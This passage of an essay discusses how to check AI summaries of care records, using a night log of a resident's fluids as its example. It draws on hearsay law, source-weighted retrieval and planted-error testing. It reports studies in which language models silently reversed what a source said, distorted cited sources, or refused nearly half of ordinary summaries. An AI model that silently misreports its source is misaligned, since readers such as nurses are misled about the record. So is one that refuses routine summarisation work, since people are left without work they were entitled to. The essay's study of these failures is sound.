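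Excluding records on motive alone would rule out too much. Charles Clark, a dissenting appeal judge, pointed out that hardly any grocer's account book would survive such a test. Under Rule 803(6) of the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a court can admit a record if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information, at or near the time, and if the organisation regularly kept such records. A witness or certificate must establish these facts. The court then presumes the record is trustworthy, but the opposing side can still keep it out by showing that the source of the information, or the way staff prepared the record, indicates "a lack of trustworthiness".

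The official notes to the rule describe two problems that also arise in care records. A police officer may record a bystander's account carefully, but that does not make the account reliable, because the bystander had no duty to be accurate. The same is true of a social worker's note of an anonymous phone call. It also matters who offers a document as evidence. One court excluded a doctor's report on an injured person when the side that had commissioned it offered it, and another accepted such a report when the opposing side offered it. By the same reasoning, a nursing home's record that a resident fell is strong evidence, because the home had reason to leave it out, while its record that nobody fell is weaker.

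A check should not simply copy the American rule. In a trial, the opposing lawyer looks for reasons to distrust a record, but nobody has that job when a nurse reads an AI summary. The rule also allows only two outcomes, admitting a record or excluding it, and a check that excluded the night log would keep the nurse from seeing what the carer wrote.

English civil courts offer a better model because they admit hearsay and then decide how much weight to give it. Section 4 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* requires them to consider anything that bears on reliability, including six listed factors. The table applies those factors to the night log.

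| What an English court may consider | The night log |
|---|---|
| Whether the party could reasonably have called the original author as a witness | The carer has gone home but has a phone |
| Whether the author made the statement at the time of the event | The carer wrote one entry at 6 a.m. for the whole night |
| Whether it is hearsay at more than one remove | The carer described their own shift, but the AI summary adds a remove |
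| Whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent | The entry protects both the carer and the home |
| Whether it is an edited or joint account, or had a particular purpose | The carer used a stock phrase that shows the home met its duty |
| Whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper weighing | Nothing suggests this |

The Act doesn't assign points or set a pass mark. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (2020) says coroners may find the same list helpful, and warns them against relying heavily on a statement whose author had "false motives". For the night log, the delay, the motive and the stock phrase all count against the entry. The top row suggests the easiest remedy, which is to ring the carer.

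### When to look for an independent source

Nobody can verify every claim in every summary, so a designer has to choose which ones to look into further. A sensible rule is to choose a claim when a false version would change what the reader does and the person or organisation being judged controls the source. Both conditions hold for the night log on a morning when the resident is confused.

The staff time needed to find a false entry depends on the type of entry. If a verification takes *t* minutes and always detects a false entry, and *a* is the record accuracy for that type, staff will spend an average of *t*/(1 − *a*) minutes for each false entry they find. Checking a drink entry by looking at the water jug might take two minutes. If half of the drink entries are false, finding one takes four minutes on average. If only 5.5% are false, it takes about 36 minutes, which may still be worthwhile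 for an allergy but not for a drink.

Software can access some independent evidence, such as a hospital letter or a reading from connected scales. For other evidence, the check can suggest that a person, for example, ask a relative or count the tablets. If no independent source exists, the check should report this and not present a second note by the same carer as confirmation.

### Matching the words to the evidence

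Changing a single verb can make an AI summary overstate the certainty of its evidence. The wording should depend on what the check found.

| What the check found | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One entry in a pre-filled template | "Ears recorded as examined" | "Ears examined, normal" |
| An entry and a recording that agree | "The doctor asked about allergies" | "The patient has no allergies" |
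| An entry that the patient disputes | "Recorded as examined; the patient says this did not happen" | Either version alone |
| A worker's judgement | "The case manager considered her unmotivated" | "She is unmotivated" |
| No entry | "No fall recorded on the form or in the accident book" | "No falls" |

Asking a model to be careful helps only a little. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, had three models write 4,500 summaries of synthetic menstrual-health records, many with missing data. Without instructions to be careful, the models stated an average of 29.7% of the uncertain claims as definite. Telling them to stay within the evidence and preserve uncertainty reduced this to 26.3%, and adding retrieved definitions of medical terms reduced it to 24.8%. But the number of uncertain claims per summary rose from 1.17 to 2.70, so the total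 number of overconfident statements may have increased. The summaries also became harder to read.

Having the software insert a fixed phrase is more dependable than relying on the model to add one. If the software can detect that a claim rests on one template entry, it can insert "recorded as" automatically. Readers would stop noticing the phrase if it appeared in every sentence, so it should appear only where the difference between what was recorded and what happened matters.

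### Support and reliability as two results

A reader can't tell from a single score which kind of problem a claim has. Suppose a developer multiplies the chance that a claim is in the record by the chance that such entries are accurate. A claim with a 99% chance of being in the record scores about 0.50 if such entries are right half the time. A claim with a 50% chance of being in the record gets the same score if such entries are right 99% of the time. Somebody should look at the resident in the first case and correct the summary in the second.

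Evidence from web search suggests that these problems arise separately. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 761,495 citations from ten language models that answered 11,200 real questions using web search. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of citations, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject in 27.1%, and the source's purpose conflicted with the question in 5.1%. All three failures occurred together in 0.42% of citations, the rate expected if they were unrelated.

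Models that did well on one measure often did badly on another. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in 8.0% of citations and distorted its sources in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources in 30.1% and distorted its sources in 12.3%. Based on the published breakdown, nearly three in ten of the citations that reflected their source were to an unsuitable type of source, and a check of faithfulness alone would have passed them.

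In one example, all ten models gave the same answer to a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs. A reader could not have told from the answer which kind of source a model had used. Quality varied more between companies than between models from the same company, which suggests that the search system matters more than the model that writes the answer. A hospital should therefore test what its check retrieves as well as how it judges.

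Seo and colleagues rated the suitability of cited web pages by type of publication, not by whether they were true, and could not retrieve 41.7% of the pages. Rating by type works less well inside a care record, where one carer's daily note can contain both "settled day" and an admission that the carer forgot a drink.

The simplest way researchers have tested to build reliability into the search is to multiply each document's relevance by a weight for its type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested this on 120 health documents, and the share of the top five results that were good rose from 48% to 72%. The method depends on labels that identify the weak sources. It can also hide a conflict between records. If the night log has a relevance of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, it scores 0.45, while a note of the daughter's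 phone call with a relevance of 0.6 and a weight of 0.9 scores 0.54. A check that retrieved only the top result would show the judge the note but not the log.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates the weights from the sources themselves. Its system answers the same questions from each source and takes a vote among the answers. It then gives more weight to sources whose answers matched the winning ones and repeats the process until the weights settle. In tests with simulated sources of differing reliability, this approach consistently beat methods that ignored reliability.

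In a care record, however, the method could reward copying. Suppose four staff notes repeat "fluids offered hourly" and the daughter reports one drink. With five sources and this single question, the formula gives each staff note a weight of 4 and the daughter a weight of −1, so it would treat whatever she said next as evidence against it. A real system would use many questions, but the same thing would happen if staff routinely copied one another's notes.

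Asking a model to rate how trustworthy each source is may achieve little. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting documents, treats all documents as equally reliable. In the paper's experiment, when a model rated the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting its answers, the score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

None of these experiments used care records. The safest way to weight each type of entry is by its accuracy in a local audit. The check should use that weight to inform the reader, not to remove entries from the search.

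### The night log, from claim to final wording

Suppose the home has audited its night logs by having someone watch one random hour on each of 20 nights, with different carers on duty. Every log recorded hourly fluids, but staff offered a drink in only 11 of the 20 hours observed. The resident's jug held a litre at 9 pm, and the day carer found 900 ml in it at 7 am.

The jug does not prove the log wrong. The carer may have offered a drink every hour to a resident who refused, or poured drinks from a trolley. But the nurse needs to know how much the resident drank, and the log contains nothing about that. The check could show her this:

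| | |
|---|---|
| **Claim in the draft** | "Staff offered fluids every hour overnight" |
| **Support** | Supported by one entry in the night log |
| **Source reliability** | Low. The carer on duty wrote it at 6 a.m., and similar entries matched 11 of 20 observed hours |
| **Independent evidence** | The jug was 100 ml lower by morning |
| **Final wording** | "Fluids recorded as offered hourly. Intake not recorded; the jug fell by only 100 ml, so she may have drunk very little." |

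On a busy morning, the nurse needs to read only the last row, and she can open the others with a click. She can offer a drink and examine the resident without first deciding whether the carer told the truth.

### Why the model should not correct the record

If a developer with evidence against the log had the model replace "hourly" with "one drink", the main problem would be that the reader couldn't tell what the carer wrote, what the model changed or why. The model's change could also be wrong.

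Language models already make changes like this without being told to. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents. In each pair, one document made a claim that fitted what models had learned in training, the other made a conflicting claim, and the rest of the text was identical. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise what each document claimed. Every model produced fewer accurate summaries of the conflicting documents, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points.

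On documents about safety-related subjects, one version of the open model Tulu 3 reported the opposite of the source, with no warning, 46.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this 1.3% of the time but refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time. Gemma 3 reported the source's claim and added a separate disclaimer in 24.4% of cases, which the researchers counted as faithful.

The three responses would affect the nurse differently if the only evidence against the log were the daughter's account.

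| Response | What the nurse reads | If the log is false | If the log is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | "Staff offered one drink overnight" | She is correctly informed, but nobody corrects the log | She may blame the carer for neglect that did not happen |
| Flagging | "The log records hourly fluids; the daughter reports one drink" | She looks into it | She loses a few minutes |
| Refusal | "No summary of fluids available" | She opens the log and may believe it | She has to find a true entry herself |

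Flagging is the best default because its worst result is a wasted check. Refusing is reasonable when the software may have opened the wrong person's record, since any summary of it could mislead. If the log turns out to be false, someone with authority over the record should amend it and leave the original visible.

Instructions to be faithful do not reliably fix the problem. They helped most of the models Zahraei and colleagues tested but made five of 15 worse. One version of Gemma 3 lost 26.3 points of accuracy on some sensitive subjects because the instructions also prohibited the disclaimers it had been using. Asking models to reason first made the problem worse in some of the larger ones. The researchers found that Claude, in its reasoning, often assessed whether the source was credible when it should have reported what the source said. This is a good reason to have one step report the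 entry and another assess it, although the study did not test that arrangement.

The study probably overstates the risk for ordinary care notes. Its documents presented false claims as the conclusions of large scientific studies. Models summarised both versions of a claim about equally well when their training didn't strongly favour either, as on disputed political questions. Their training also wouldn't favour one account of what a particular resident drank. The risk is greater for an entry that looks medically wrong but is true, such as an unusual dose that a specialist chose deliberately.

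### Planting false entries

An organisation can test the whole design by putting known errors into a copy of the record and counting how many reach the output unflagged. The paired documents in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* are a good pattern to follow. For each test, a clinician makes two copies of a record that differ in one entry, and the system summarises both. Any difference in how the summaries present the fact in that entry should then come from the alteration, apart from random variation, which repeated runs can measure.

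The planted errors should include some that another entry contradicts, some that only an outside source contradicts and some that nothing contradicts. A few should be repeated across several copied notes. The tester should also plant surprising truths, such as a correct but unusual dose, to see whether the model "corrects" them. These invented results show what the count might look like, with 50 planted errors in each row.

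| What contradicts the error | Stated as fact | Attributed, no warning | Flagged with the conflict | Left out or silently changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another entry | 6 | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| An outside source | 9 | 19 | 16 | 6 |
| Nothing | 12 | 33 | 0 | 5 |

Here the system stated 27 of the 150 errors (18%) as plain fact. It presented another 62 with wording such as "recorded as", which is the best any system can do when nothing contradicts the entry. But 29 of those 62 had contradicting evidence that the system failed to find or use. Errors that it left out or silently changed should not count as successes, because the reader learned nothing about them.

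A system could do well on this test by attaching a warning to everything, so the tester also has to count warnings on the unaltered copies. Running a plain grounding check on the same records provides a useful comparison.

A perfect result on a small test is weak evidence. If a check catches all 60 planted errors, it could still miss up to about 5% of such errors (roughly 3 divided by the number planted, at 95% confidence). The supplier should not know which entries are false. The altered copies of the records have to stay completely separate from the live system, because a planted allergy that reached a real patient's record would do the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent.

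### Cost, privacy and tired readers

The main expense in this design is people's time rather than computing. Auditing 20 entries of each of ten types, at 15 minutes per entry, would take 50 hours, and staff would have to repeat part of the audit whenever a form changed. A small care home could start with the two or three types of entry that nurses act on most, or share the work with other homes that use the same forms.

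Too many warnings would make the check useless. Suppose a home has 30 residents and each resident's summary contains 28 claims, or 840 in all. If 5% of the claims are false, and the check flags 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones, staff will see about 113 warnings at each handover, and only 30% will be right. Nurses would soon learn to click past them. If the check covered only types of entry that are false half the time, with the same detection and false alarm rates, 89% of its warnings would be right. The home should limit warnings to claims that someone can act on during the shift, and put the rest in a monthly report to managers.

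Independent sources can intrude on people's privacy. A camera that confirms a night check also films a resident in bed, and a relative who mentions a drink during a phone call may not expect the remark to become evidence against a carer. Checking a water jug or counting tablets reveals much less. The designer should choose the least intrusive source that can settle the question, and decide who can see the data and when to delete it. Most readers of a summary need to know that the night carer wrote an entry, but not the carer's name.

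Managers could also use provenance data to score each worker's honesty, but they should not. With 20 audited entries per carer, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, too wide to compare two carers fairly. Carers who expected to be scored would also have good reason to leave out "I forgot the two o'clock drink", the most useful sentence in the note. Reliability should therefore be measured for each type of entry instead of each carer. If night logs are often wrong across many carers, the likely causes are the form, the staffing or the way managers respond to empty boxes.

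Some individuals do falsify records, as the inquests into deaths on mental health wards showed, and managers could argue that ignoring evidence of this would be negligent. A suspicious entry about a serious event does need investigation, but by someone who can hear the worker's explanation, because an automatic score cannot distinguish a carer who invented a check from one who did it and wrote it up late.

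### When a plain grounding check is enough

A plain check is enough for many tasks where the question is only about what is in the record. For example, a clerk may need the appointment date from a hospital letter, a billing coder may want to know what a doctor documented, or a lawyer may need every note that mentions a fall. A plain check is also enough for types of entry that did well in a recent local audit, and for low-stakes summaries whose readers will open the original notes anyway.

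Checking a summary against the record is no longer enough once the summary goes to people who don't know how the notes were written. A night nurse can allow for the phrase "fluids offered hourly" in her own care home's notes, but a hospital doctor reading it in a transfer letter cannot, so the words "recorded as" matter most in the letter.
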